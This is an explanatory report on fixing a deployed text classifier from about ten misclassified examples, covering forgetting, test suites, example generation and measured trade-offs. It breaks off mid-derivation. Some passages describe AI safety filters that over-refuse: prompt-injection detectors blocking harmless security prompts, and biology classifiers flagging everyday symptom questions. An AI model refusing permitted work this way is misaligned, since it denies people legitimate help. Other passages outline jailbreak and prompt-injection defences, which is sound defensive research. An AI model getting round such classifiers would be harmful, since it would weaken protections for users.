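# Correcting a deployed text classifier from a few misclassified examples

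## The problem: correcting one kind of error without causing others

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a review. Modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. A classifier can be right about nine in ten ordinary inputs and still fail on almost every input of one particular kind. Its maintainers may discover this only after release, when they have perhaps ten examples of the failure. Training the classifier further on those examples will often remove the error, but it can also make it mislabel inputs it previously got right.

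Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a failure of this sort in the paid sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. One batch of test sentences followed the pattern of "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which a human reader takes as mild praise, or at worst as neutral. Microsoft's and Amazon's services got every sentence in the batch wrong, and Google's got 90.4% wrong. BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018, did little better. After training for sentiment it scored 92.7% on a standard benchmark and failed 84.8% of the batch. (RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, failed only 7.2%, so the construction was not beyond models of that size.)

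Negation remained a problem for later classifiers. In *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), two newer sentiment classifiers scored 46.92% and 70.52% on sentences whose sentiment depends on negation, where random guessing would score about 50%. Classifiers can also fail on a particular topic rather than a grammatical construction. In June 2020 YouTube briefly blocked a popular chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content, and its owner, Antonio Radić, suspected that talk of black against white had triggered a filter. Nobody confirmed this, but it was plausible enough that *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2020) gathered 681,995 comments from chess channels to look for hate-speech classifiers that misclassify them. In this report, a *phenomenon* is the one kind of input that the classifier gets wrong and the fix should correct.

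### From a language model to a classifier

Most teams build a classifier from a pretrained model, a neural network that has already learned a good deal about language from large amounts of unlabelled text. They add a small output layer with one output per label, then continue training on labelled examples of their task. This further training is called *fine-tuning*. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) called it the de facto standard for language tasks in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*.

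Whatever the network has learned sits in its parameters, written $\theta$, of which the base version of BERT has about 110 million. For an input $x$ the network computes one raw score per label, the *logit* $l_y$. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_\theta(x,y) = \frac{e^{l_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{l_{y'}}}$$

The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. Suppose the plane sentence gets a logit of 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive". The probabilities are then about 0.88 and 0.12, so the classifier wrongly predicts "negative".

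Training needs a number for how wrong. The usual one is the *cross-entropy loss*, $-\log p_\theta(x,y)$, where $y$ is the correct label. For the plane sentence it comes to about 2.1; had "negative" been the right answer, it would have been about 0.13. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A *gradient step* then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

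$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. One complete pass over a training set in this manner is an *epoch*.

The step accounts only for the examples used to compute it, but the same parameters produce the output for every other input. A step that moves the plane sentence towards "positive" therefore also shifts the logits of other sentences, and some of those end up with the wrong label. In extreme cases, the network loses its earlier abilities altogether, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989. They trained a small network on sums involving 1 until it got them all right, then trained it on sums involving 2. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer do the old ones. The damage was catastrophic only when the new material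 came after the old rather than mixed with it, which is why retraining on everything is the obvious remedy, however much computation it takes. A BERT classifier that learns from ten new examples forgets far less than their network did, typically losing a few percentage points of accuracy or less, but even that can be too much.

### Three tasks

Much of the direct evidence on few-example correction comes from *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites* (Malon, Li and Kruus, 2022; NLU is natural language understanding). The study used BERT classifiers for three English-language tasks, with failing examples from two published collections of test sentences, HANS and CheckList.

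*Sentiment classification* is the task of deciding whether a text is favourable. For example, "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" should be classified as positive. The training data, SST-2, has only two labels, positive and negative.

*Duplicate-question detection* is the task of deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. The data come from Quora, a question site that benefits from merging repeats. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT classifier that was 91.1% accurate on ordinary pairs. They gave it pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", which have different meanings, and it labeled 98% of them duplicates.

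*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). For example, "The judge left" does not follow from "If the lawyer slept, the judge left", because the lawyer may not have slept. Malon and colleagues' classifier was right on 83.8% of ordinary pairs from MNLI, a dataset that draws on fiction, letters, telephone speech and government reports, but on essentially none of the pairs built around such an "if" clause.

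The inference task brings a small complication, because the labels on the HANS examples do not match the classifier's. HANS distinguishes only entailment from non-entailment, while the classifier has three outputs. Malon and colleagues therefore add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction and train on the logarithm of the sum:

$$\log\bigl(p_\theta(x,\text{neutral}) + p_\theta(x,\text{contradiction})\bigr)$$

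A gradient step on this quantity lowers the entailment logit $l_e$ and raises the other two logits in proportion to their labels' current probabilities, so nobody has to decide which of those two labels is correct.

### The formal statement

Malon and colleagues start from a model $p_\theta$ and four sets of labelled examples, no two of which overlap:

- $X$, the original training set, with tens or hundreds of thousands of examples;
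- $X'$, the *debugging examples*, usually ten, all of one phenomenon;
- $X_{\text{test}}$, the test set of the original task;
- $X'_{\text{test}}$, held-out examples of the phenomenon, often close to a thousand.

The share of $X'_{\text{test}}$ that a model gets right is its *debugging accuracy*, and the share of $X_{\text{test}}$ is its *original accuracy*. The task is to find new parameters $\theta'$ that make debugging accuracy high at the least cost in original accuracy, and to find them quickly: in seconds or minutes, where retraining takes hours. (The paper prints its loss as $-p\log p$, almost certainly a slip for $-\log p$. Gradient steps on the printed formula would push the correct label's probability further down whenever it started below about 0.37.)

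Keeping $X'$ separate from $X'_{\text{test}}$ matters because a network with 110 million parameters can memorize ten sentences, so classifying those ten correctly is no evidence that it will classify a new one correctly.

The statement fixes no rate of exchange between the two accuracies, and there is no general one to fix. It depends on how common the phenomenon is. Imagine a classifier that handles 100,000 inputs a day, of which 1% belong to the phenomenon, and that gets all of those wrong. A perfect fix gains 1,000 correct answers a day. If the same fix takes one percentage point off accuracy on everything else, it loses 990, and the users are hardly better off. With the phenomenon at 0.1% of traffic, the gain is 100 and the loss 999. If $f$ is the phenomenon's share of the traffic and all errors do equal harm, a fix pays for itself only when

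$$f \times (\text{gain in debugging accuracy}) > (1-f) \times (\text{loss in original accuracy})$$

Errors are rarely equally harmful, and a maintainer might accept more errors overall to remove an offensive or dangerous one. Still, the arithmetic shows why a difference of half a percentage point in original accuracy matters.

A single model must also handle every input without being told which kind it is. Without this condition, the problem would be nearly trivial, because the maintainers could keep the old model for ordinary inputs, train a second one for the phenomenon, and lose no original accuracy. Malon and colleagues point out that some contemporary work on few-example correction assumed that test inputs were marked as needing a correction or not. Real inputs aren't marked this way, and recognising a member of the phenomenon may be about as hard as classifying it correctly.

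### Neighbouring problems

Several established problems in machine learning closely resemble this one, and methods developed for one are often used on the others. The problems differ in the resources available to the maintainers and in what counts as success.

| Problem | What the maintainers have | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting one phenomenon | A trained model, its training set, about ten examples of the phenomenon | Accuracy on unseen examples of the phenomenon and on the original test set |
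| Full retraining | The same data, plus hours of computing | The same two accuracies |
| Few-shot learning | A few examples of each new class | Accuracy on the new classes |
| Domain adaptation | Examples of a new kind of text, such as medical notes | Accuracy on the new kind of text |
| Editing a single fact | One changed fact | Whether the model gives the new fact, sometimes also in paraphrase, and how far its other performance drops |

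Full retraining is another solution to the same problem, but its drawback is the time it takes. Few-shot learning and domain adaptation have different goals. Neither usually requires preserving the model's old performance, and few-shot learning adds new labels, whereas a sentiment classifier that misreads "but it wasn't" already has all the labels it needs.

Fact editing comes closest, because it does count damage to the rest of the model. A typical edit changes who holds some office. As Malon and colleagues observe, that usually means re-linking particular words in the example, and a researcher with only one example must test the edit on that example or on rewordings of it. A phenomenon can involve "deeper semantics", as in the plane sentence, where a short final clause reverses everything before it. The model has to learn that such a clause can do the same in sentences about hotels and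 dentists. Ten examples give it some chance of learning this, and the held-out set measures whether it did.

The phrase "newly misclassified" has two meanings in this literature, and mixing them up makes some of the methods unintelligible. Lin and colleagues study a question-answering model that meets changing inputs after release. Annotators label only the inputs that users report as errors, and the maintainers refine the model on those. In that setting the new errors are inputs the deployed model got wrong in use, and they correspond to the debugging examples. Malon and colleagues use the phrase for something else. They make a trial fix, with parameters $\theta_{X'}$, and then look through the *original training set* for examples that the old model classified correctly and the trial fix gets wrong:

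$$\arg\max_{y'} p_\theta(x,y') = y \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_{y'} p_{\theta_{X'}}(x,y') \neq y, \qquad (x,y)\in X$$

These are *in-danger examples*. They already have labels, so they need no further annotation. Which examples are in danger depends on the attempted fix. Debugging examples pull the parameters toward the needed correction, while in-danger examples pull them in the opposite direction, away from changes that would break other predictions.

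### Where fine-tuned classifiers are in use

Large language models can now classify text from a written instruction without fine-tuning, sometimes better than dedicated classifiers can. Dedicated classifiers are still used largely because many services need to classify every input quickly and cheaply.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, the machine-learning filter that the streaming site Twitch offers its streamers for live chat. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of hateful messages, fewer than language models caught when prompted with Twitch's guidelines. Yet even at a milder setting, it flagged 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words in an educational or empowering way, which the guidelines expressly allow. These false positives are a narrow phenomenon in the sense above.

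Filters placed in front of language models have a similar weakness. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors for prompt injection (text that tries to override a language model's instructions), including versions of the BERT relatives DistilBERT and DeBERTa. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms, still blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be hard, so this figure does not estimate the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic. No threshold for raising an alarm kept the detectors' F1 at 0.95 or more while holding false alarms on these prompts to 10%.

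When Shire and Kim changed the training data, the result was more worrying for anyone planning a fix from a handful of examples. Adding harmless examples that resemble attacks nearly eliminated the false alarms on test prompts constructed in a similar way, but most of the false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. If their held-out set had contained only the first kind of prompt, they would have thought they had fixed the problem.

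Guard models built on larger language models can also raise false alarms when harmless prompts contain suspicious-looking words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one of them, Granite, flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one such trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, though two other models in the comparison raised no false alarms.

Anthropic uses smaller AI systems as classifiers to screen requests to its Claude Fable 5 model, and sends flagged requests to a less capable model. At launch, it deliberately had the classifiers flag almost all of biology, so they also flagged everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Developers complained, and in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, cites such interventions as one reason his users wanted to rely less on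 Claude.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a much larger effort than a ten-example fix. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should flag, consulted experts, developed new training data and retrained the classifier. Diversions on biology questions fell by about 85% in the company's tests. The update came out on 7 August, almost two months after the launch.

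## Collecting the failing examples and setting tests aside

Reports of a classifier's errors arrive unsorted, and some turn out not to be errors. Before any training, the maintainers have to group the reports, check the labels, choose the debugging examples and set others aside for testing. They should also add near misses, which are inputs that resemble the failing examples but that the old model classified correctly.

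### Finding a group narrow enough to fix

"Sentences with negation" is far too broad a category to fix with ten examples. Ribeiro and colleagues' BERT sentiment classifier got most of the plane sentences wrong, but it correctly classified 91.5% of the ordinary benchmark sentences that contain some negation. Ten of those benchmark sentences drawn at random would include about one error.

Finer categories can be too broad as well. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), who introduced HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference classifiers call a sentence entailed whenever all its words appear in the sentence before it. They tested BERT on pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. In some pairs, the first sentence joined two nouns with "and". For example, "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". BERT got 39% of these right.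 Other pairs swapped subject and object, and BERT got none of them right. The shortcut was the same in both cases, but a maintainer would do better to treat them as two phenomena.

A practical test of whether a group holds together comes from *Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023). Train the model on part of the group, mixed with the original training data, and see whether it improves on the rest of the group. For a group $c$, validation data $D_{\text{val}}$, the old model $M$ and the retrained model $M'$:

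$$\text{GC}(c) = \text{Acc}(M', c_{\text{val}}) - \text{Acc}(M, c_{\text{val}})$$
$$\text{IC}(c) = \text{Acc}(M, D_{\text{val}}) - \text{Acc}(M', D_{\text{val}})$$

In effect, GC ("generalization in context") is the gain in debugging accuracy, and IC ("interference in context") is the loss in original accuracy. Random groups of sentiment examples had a GC of about −0.001, because learning some random sentences doesn't help with others.

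He and colleagues also automated the grouping. They clustered validation examples by the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer, which grouped examples that the model represents similarly. On the inference task, these clusters had an average GC of 0.028 and an IC slightly below zero, so the extra training did no damage. Clusters based on a general-purpose measure of sentence similarity had a GC of only 0.0013. The worst result was on sentiment data, when all examples in a cluster had to have the same label. GC rose to 0.13, but IC rose to 0.19, a loss of 19 percentage points. He and colleagues attribute this to the model simply becoming more likely to predict the cluster's label. Debugging examples often share a label too, so training on them can have the same effect.

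Clustering needs hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, so a team with forty error reports will have to group them by reading them. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool that keeps examples in a tree of topics for this purpose. For instance, when a sentiment classifier marked "I am an undocumented new hire" as negative, the user filed the error under "immigration", a subtopic of "sensitive". If the errors fall into a great many groups, He and colleagues advise against patching them, because the model is probably undertrained and needs better data first.

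No one has a rule for how narrow an error category must be for a few examples to correct it. Malon and colleagues thought the categories in a 2021 study by Pasunuru and colleagues were too broad for this, but they judged this from the results rather than from any property of the categories.

### Checking the labels

With only ten training examples, a wrong label that would hardly matter among 100,000 is a tenth of the evidence, and the usual methods keep training until the model reproduces it.

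Some apparent errors come from inconsistent labels in the original data. Every clustering of the Quora questions that He and colleagues tried had high interference. When they read the clusters, they found similar pairs with opposite labels. "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" were labeled duplicates, while "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" were not. Trial runs with extra data brought no tangible benefit, so they dropped the task and recommended cleaning the data.

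The choice of labeller also matters. McCoy and colleagues had people label a sample of HANS. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy, while crowd workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 of 200 workers for failing simple control questions. At 76% accuracy, about a quarter of the debugging examples would have the wrong label.

On political or personal subjects, the right labellers may be the people the texts are about. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked 24 progressives and conservatives to find political comments that a toxicity filter flagged even though they were acceptable. Participants wrote some comments from their own side and some on behalf of the other side. Raters who held the relevant views accepted the comments written on behalf of the other side about half as often as those written from the participants' own side.

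Some cases have no clear answer. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version of the tool that added a "Not sure" button for them. Such examples are best left out of both the fix and the test.

### Choosing the ten, holding out the rest, adding near misses

Even correctly labeled, ten examples can share an accidental feature that the model will learn instead of the phenomenon. Khani and Ribeiro (2023) demonstrated this in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*. From Amazon reviews that mention "battery life" or "my skin", they picked ten in which every battery review was positive and every skin review negative, then trained a BERT classifier on these and more reviews with the same bias. Its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.6% on biased reviews but fell from 82.6% to 80.7% on all battery and skin reviews. A held-out set from the same biased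 source would have hidden that drop.

The team should therefore split the examples into a debugging set and a held-out set before any training, and keep near-copies in the same set. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production classifier that screens requests to AI agents. Its developers divide examples into a discovery pool and held-out pools before they change anything, and they keep near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from one attack campaign together. If thirty of forty reports are copies of one complaint, the team has only about eleven independent examples. Very few will be left for testing, so the test score will be rough.

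A model can pass a held-out set that contains only failures by giving the new answer to everything that looks similar. When Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a sentiment classifier on neutral statements about immigration that it had marked negative, it began labeling nearly every statement about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Another classifier, which a company used to find tasks in emails, had missed "the experiment will be run next week". After the fix, it wrongly flagged "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task.

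When McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI plus thousands of HANS-like examples, its accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. An example of an entailed passive is "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". The added examples included passives with the opposite label but no entailed passives, so the model had probably learned to label every passive as non-entailment.

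Near misses guard against overcorrection. They are inputs that share the wording of the failures but that the old model already classified correctly. The maintainers have to guess how the model might overdo the correction, then write or collect near misses to match. They use some in the fix and hold out others for the test. In-danger examples instead come from the original training set, and the maintainers can identify them only once they have a trial fix.

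### Suites built from templates

Researchers rarely have a thousand real reports of one error, so they write a sentence pattern and fill in the blanks. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList patterns is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Using "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". All are negative, so the user can label them all at once. Longer word lists can produce hundreds of sentences. To extend the lists, the tool uses RoBERTa to suggest words for a blank, as in "I really ___ the flight", and the user sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral.

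Even newcomers can do this quickly. In a two-hour study with 18 practitioners, those who had the templates and a list of language abilities to test wrote an average of 13.5 tests, with 198 sentences each. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests, with about seven sentences each. Participants in the first group found an average of 6.2 bugs that they rated worth fixing, compared with 2.2 in the unaided group.

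CheckList also contains tests whose examples have no labels. One kind, for example, swaps a place name and checks that the prediction stays the same. Such tests can reveal a failure, but their examples cannot be used directly for debugging because they do not include the correct answer.

HANS has a more specific purpose. Its templates target three shortcuts: that a sentence entails anything built from its words, any unbroken stretch of it, or any complete clause inside it. For each shortcut there are five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, with 1,000 examples per template. One template reads:

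$$\text{The } N_1 \; P \text{ the } N_2 \; V \;\not\rightarrow\; \text{The } N_2 \; V$$

Filling the template with two nouns, a preposition and a verb gives "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran", although it contains those three words in a row. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible. Where a template depended on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar verbs cannot explain the errors. The training data can explain them, because 2,158 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs support the broadest shortcut and only 261 contradict it.

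### How Malon and colleagues reused the suites

Malon and colleagues turned 13 suites from HANS and CheckList, which were built to diagnose models, into repair problems. They took the five HANS subcases and the five Quora suites on which their models did worst, all with accuracy below 1%. For sentiment, they first discarded suites that needed a "neutral" label, which their two-label classifier lacked. Among the remaining suites, the classifier fell below its usual 92.5% accuracy on three, scoring 44.8%, 61.6% and 79.3%. These three leave less room for improvement than the HANS and Quora suites because the classifier already gets many of their examples right.

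They drew ten debugging examples at random from each suite and kept the rest for testing, which left 990 test examples for each HANS subcase and usually about 1,000 for each Quora suite. A maintainer working from real error reports won't have a test set this large.

HANS has two labels, while the classifier has three, because McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction after finding that annotators could often justify either. For example, if "The actor was helped by the judge", the actor may also have helped the judge (neutral), but the sentence suggests that the actor did not (contradiction). Malon and colleagues train on the sum of the neutral and contradiction probabilities, as described earlier.

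McCoy and colleagues instead took the most probable of the three labels and then converted it to entailment or non-entailment. This can give a different result from adding the probabilities of the two non-entailment labels. If entailment has a probability of 0.4 and the other two labels have 0.3 each, the sum favours non-entailment, but the most probable label is entailment. McCoy and colleagues found little difference in practice, since their models almost always assigned more than half the probability to one label.

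The design's bigger weakness, which Malon and colleagues raise themselves, is that template suites are too easily learned. The ten debugging examples and the 990 test examples share a few sentence shapes and a small vocabulary, so a model can do well by recognising the template. Several methods reached 100% debugging accuracy on many suites, which left only small differences to compare. Malon and colleagues call for suites without templates, covering phenomena that are harder to learn but still narrow enough to learn from a few examples. They suggest writing the examples by hand or sorting existing misclassifications.

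HANS tests are also one-sided, because each subcase has a single label. The debugging test for the passive suite contains only passives that are not entailed, so a model that labeled every passive as not entailed would score 100%.

Learning from templates can carry over to other sentences, though. After training on 30,000 HANS-like examples, McCoy and colleagues' BERT model also did much better on short comparisons from another research group's dataset, and somewhat better on long ones. It is unclear whether training on ten examples would carry over in the same way.

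### Generating more examples from a few

A language model can generate the variations that a template lacks. In AdaTest, the user starts with a few examples of a topic, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, writes dozens of similar ones. The tool runs them through the classifier and shows the most likely failures first. The user keeps the valid ones, and the tool adds them to the next prompt. After training the classifier on the results, the user searches again for errors that the fix has caused.

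Ribeiro and Lundberg compared this with ordinary templates on six Quora topics and six sentiment topics. Each AdaTest fix grew from five seed examples to an average of 42 for Quora and 56 for sentiment, while each template fix used 50. To limit forgetting, they mixed in an equal amount of original training data. The accuracies after fixing all six topics of a task were as follows (PAWS and DynaSent are harder datasets from outside the training data):

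| Test set | Before | After template fix | After AdaTest fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora validation | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| PAWS question pairs | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment validation | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| DynaSent sentiment | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

Models learned the underlying distinction much better from the varied examples, as the results on outside datasets show. Training on AdaTest's examples also fixed other topics and rarely broke any, whereas training on the template data often broke some. Ordinary accuracy on Quora fell by a statistically significant 0.8 points, although Ribeiro and Lundberg call the effect on ordinary accuracy negligible or non-significant. A loss of that size can outweigh the benefit of fixing a rare phenomenon. The repeated search was essential because models trained only on the first round of AdaTest examples also tended to break other topics.

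Khani and Ribeiro found that AdaTest's users had stopped too early. Their system, CoDev, trains a small *local* model on the phenomenon alone, alongside the *global* model, which has to handle all inputs. GPT-3 then generates inputs on which the two models disagree, and a person labels them. Each disagreement means that either the global model has not learned the phenomenon or the local model has learned it incorrectly, so each label corrects one of them.

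A toy model illustrates the idea. It predicts a number as a weighted sum of three features and always picks the smallest weights that fit its data. In the phenomenon, the first two features are always equal. One example, $[1,1,0]$ with the answer 2, gives the local model the weights $[1,1,0]$. The global model must also fit an original example, $[0,1,1]$ with the answer 2, and ends up with $[\tfrac23,\tfrac43,\tfrac23]$. Both models fit the known example of the phenomenon perfectly. But for the input $[0,0,1]$ the local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts ⅔, a disagreement that randomly chosen examples might never have revealed. Once a person labels this input 0, the global weights become $[0,2,0]$ and the two models agree on the phenomenon.

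CoDev quickly found about five more kinds of bug in each of six Quora topics that AdaTest's users had declared fixed. Khani and Ribeiro then checked whether adding a second topic damaged the first, by labelling 50 sentences on which the models before and after the addition disagreed. The second topic broke 24 sentences and fixed 2 with AdaTest's data, and broke 7 and fixed 5 with CoDev's. These counts cover only disagreements, so they are not error rates on ordinary input. CoDev also started from AdaTest's examples and added to them, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. In the battery and skin experiment, CoDev began with the same ten biased reviews and reached 94.5% on all the reviews, with a highly accurate classifier standing in for the human labeller.

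Targeted Data Generation combines CoDev's generator with the automatic grouping described above. Twelve people each spent up to 90 minutes on one difficult group. In the inference task, average accuracy on ten such groups rose from 60.6% to 64.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 93.46% to 93.62%. In the sentiment task, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.0% for two groups and from 93.8% to 94.3% overall, though the overall gain amounts to two or three sentences in a test set of 436. These improvements are far smaller than those on template suites, which supports Malon and colleagues' suspicion that templates make the problem look easy.

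The grouping step improved accuracy. When He and colleagues generated sentiment examples from random sentences instead, accuracy fell to 78.9% on the difficult groups and to 93.2% overall.

### Updating safety classifiers from observed failures

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, went further and started from a single observed case of each type of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a language model's safety training. Their classifier screens requests to the model for such prompts. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of each case. They fine-tuned the classifier on these variants and harmless requests, then set its threshold so that it would refuse as many requests as before.

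After the update, 12% of attacks still succeeded when training included no variants of the observed case, compared with about 1.3% when it included the full number. In the run without variants, the observed case was repeated until the training set was equally large, so the improvement came from the variety of examples rather than the amount of training. The fix was weaker against altered versions of each attack type, where successful attacks fell more than 15-fold, compared with more than 240-fold on the original versions. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the test may understate the rise because its harmless requests came from the same collection as those used in training.

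All this depends on someone noticing the first failure. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety classifier that learns from failures found in live traffic, with minimal human confirmation. It also points out blind spots in two earlier systems. Lattice looks for gaps with a second classifier, so it never discovers an attack that both classifiers miss. AdaptiveGuard adapts only when an input looks unusual, so harmful requests in ordinary language may go unnoticed. *LiSA* (2026) turns occasional user reports into reusable rules, on the grounds that such reports are too sparse for repeated retraining. Each of these methods collects a biased sample of the failures, and a held-out set collected the same way will have the same bias.

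### How wrong labels spread

Peng and colleagues' method gives every variant the label of the observed case, so one harmless request mislabeled as an attack can produce 1,000 mislabeled examples. The method suits jailbreaks because a variant of an attack is usually still an attack. It is riskier for sentiment and entailment, where a small change of wording can reverse the correct label. When He and colleagues multiplied the difficult inference examples with an automatic paraphrasing program, overall accuracy dropped from 93.5% to 86.5%. A likely cause is that some paraphrases changed the meaning.

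In *HILDIF*, Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) measured how much a human check helps. They picked five examples of HANS-like errors and had a program find the ten training examples that most influenced the model's prediction on each. An expert scored each training example from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the error, and the program made ten variants of it for each point of its score, by substituting synonyms or translating the text into another language and back. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs of the lexical-overlap kind rose from 1.0% to 18.2%. Without the expert's scores, when every training example got the full 50 variants, it reached only 2.9%. With the scores but with the five starting examples chosen at random instead of by hand, it reached only 3.6%. All three results are well below the 50% that guessing would achieve, but they show how easily irrelevant examples can outweigh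 a few good ones.

Having a person label every generated example does not remove the problem, because of how the tools select examples. In Targeted Data Generation, a sentence joins the training set only when the user's label differs from the model's prediction. Suppose a user labels 1,000 sentences in a two-label task and gets 2% of them wrong. If the model is wrong on 400 of the sentences, the user adds about 392 correct labels and 12 wrong ones, an error rate of 3%. If the model is wrong on only 70, the user adds about 69 correct labels and 19 wrong ones, an error rate of 21%. As the model improves, the user's mistakes make up a larger share of the disagreements, so later rounds of generation need more careful labelling than early ones.

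*Persona Guardrail* uses a stronger model to judge each unlabelled example without seeing the guardrail's decision. When the two disagree, the example is not automatically treated as an error. An independent review settles its label before it counts in any reported score. The review also covers a sample of the cases where they agree, since two models can make the same mistake.

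## Training on the failing examples alone, and why it breaks other predictions

The simplest fix is to train the classifier only on the ten debugging examples. Malon and colleagues adapted this method from work by Zhu and colleagues (2020) on changing single facts in language models, and call it *intensive fine-tuning*. It removed nearly all the errors on most of their 13 suites, but it also broke predictions that had been correct, especially in the inference task.

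### The procedure

1. Start from the parameters of the deployed model, $\theta_0 = \theta$.
2. Make one pass over the debugging examples $X'$, updating the parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_\theta(x,y)$.
3. Stop if the model now gives every debugging example its correct label. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Malon and colleagues make the updates with Adam, a common refinement of the gradient step. A plain gradient step changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides the gradient by its own recent size:

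$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so the fraction is close to 1 or −1. Almost every parameter therefore moves by the full learning rate, even if it contributed very little to the error.

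No suite needed more than three passes. Ten examples fit in one of Malon and colleagues' batches, so a pass is probably a single Adam step. The fix for the suite with "if" clauses took 10.89 seconds.

### What the fix gained and what it cost

| Task | Suite | Debugging accuracy | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | "If" clause | 0.0% → 100% | 83.8% → 81.3% |
| Inference | Past participle | 0.1% → 100% | 83.8% → 80.4% |
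| Inference | Clauses joined by "or" | 0.5% → 100% | 83.8% → 80.7% |
| Inference | Passive | 0.4% → 92.9% | 83.8% → 82.7% |
| Inference | Noun phrase or clause | 0.6% → 100% | 83.8% → 81.1% |
| Duplicates | Order of two actions | 0.0% → 73.1% | 91.3% → 90.9% |
| Duplicates | "Or" against "and" | 0.0% → 100% | 91.3% → 90.9% |
| Duplicates | Before or after a life change | 0.2% → 100% | 91.3% → 91.0% |
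| Duplicates | Active and passive, people | 0.5% → 92.2% | 91.3% → 91.0% |
| Duplicates | Active and passive, general | 0.9% → 81.9% | 91.3% → 91.0% |
| Sentiment | "Used to, but now" | 79.3% → 86.0% | 92.5% → 91.4% |
| Sentiment | Negation at a distance | 44.8% → 100% | 92.5% → 91.7% |
| Sentiment | The writer's opinion against others' | 61.6% → 60.2% | 92.5% → 91.5% |

Whether the inference fixes reduce errors overall depends on how often the phenomenon occurs. By the break-even rule given earlier, the past-participle fix does so only if the phenomenon makes up more than 3.3% of the traffic. In MNLI's training data, fewer than 0.1% of the pairs contradict the word-overlap shortcut. On traffic like that, the corrected classifier would make more mistakes than the old one. The duplicate-question fixes have much lower break-even points, such as about 0.4% for the "or" against "and" fix.

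Accuracy on the distant-negation suite reached 100%, but every sentence in that suite is negative, so the fix may simply have made the model more likely to predict "negative". This is the risk described earlier for examples that share a label. The other two sentiment suites contain both positive and negative sentences, and one improved by 6.7 points while the other got slightly worse. All the inference and duplicate-question suites in the study also have a single label, so their results may have the same explanation. Malon and colleagues don't report which original examples the model newly got wrong, so this remains a guess.

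Having a single label can't be the full explanation, since the suite on the order of two actions also has a single label and reached only 73.1%. The stopping rule may partly explain that result. Training ends as soon as all ten examples are on the right side of the boundary, however narrowly, so similar sentences may still be on the wrong side.

Malon and colleagues also varied the number of debugging examples on the "if" suite, repeating each run with eight different samples. Five examples did not reliably give good debugging accuracy. With twenty, original accuracy fell, possibly because the model had to fit more examples before training could stop. The figures in the table appear to come from one sample of ten examples per suite, so small differences between them mean little.

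### How one correction changes another prediction

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, worked out how far a correction to one example should move the model's output on another. Write $f(x)$ for the list of logits that the model computes for input $x$. Let $x_i$ be the example under correction, with correct label $y_i$, and let $x_j$ be some other input that the model already gets right. One plain gradient step on $x_i$ changes the parameters by

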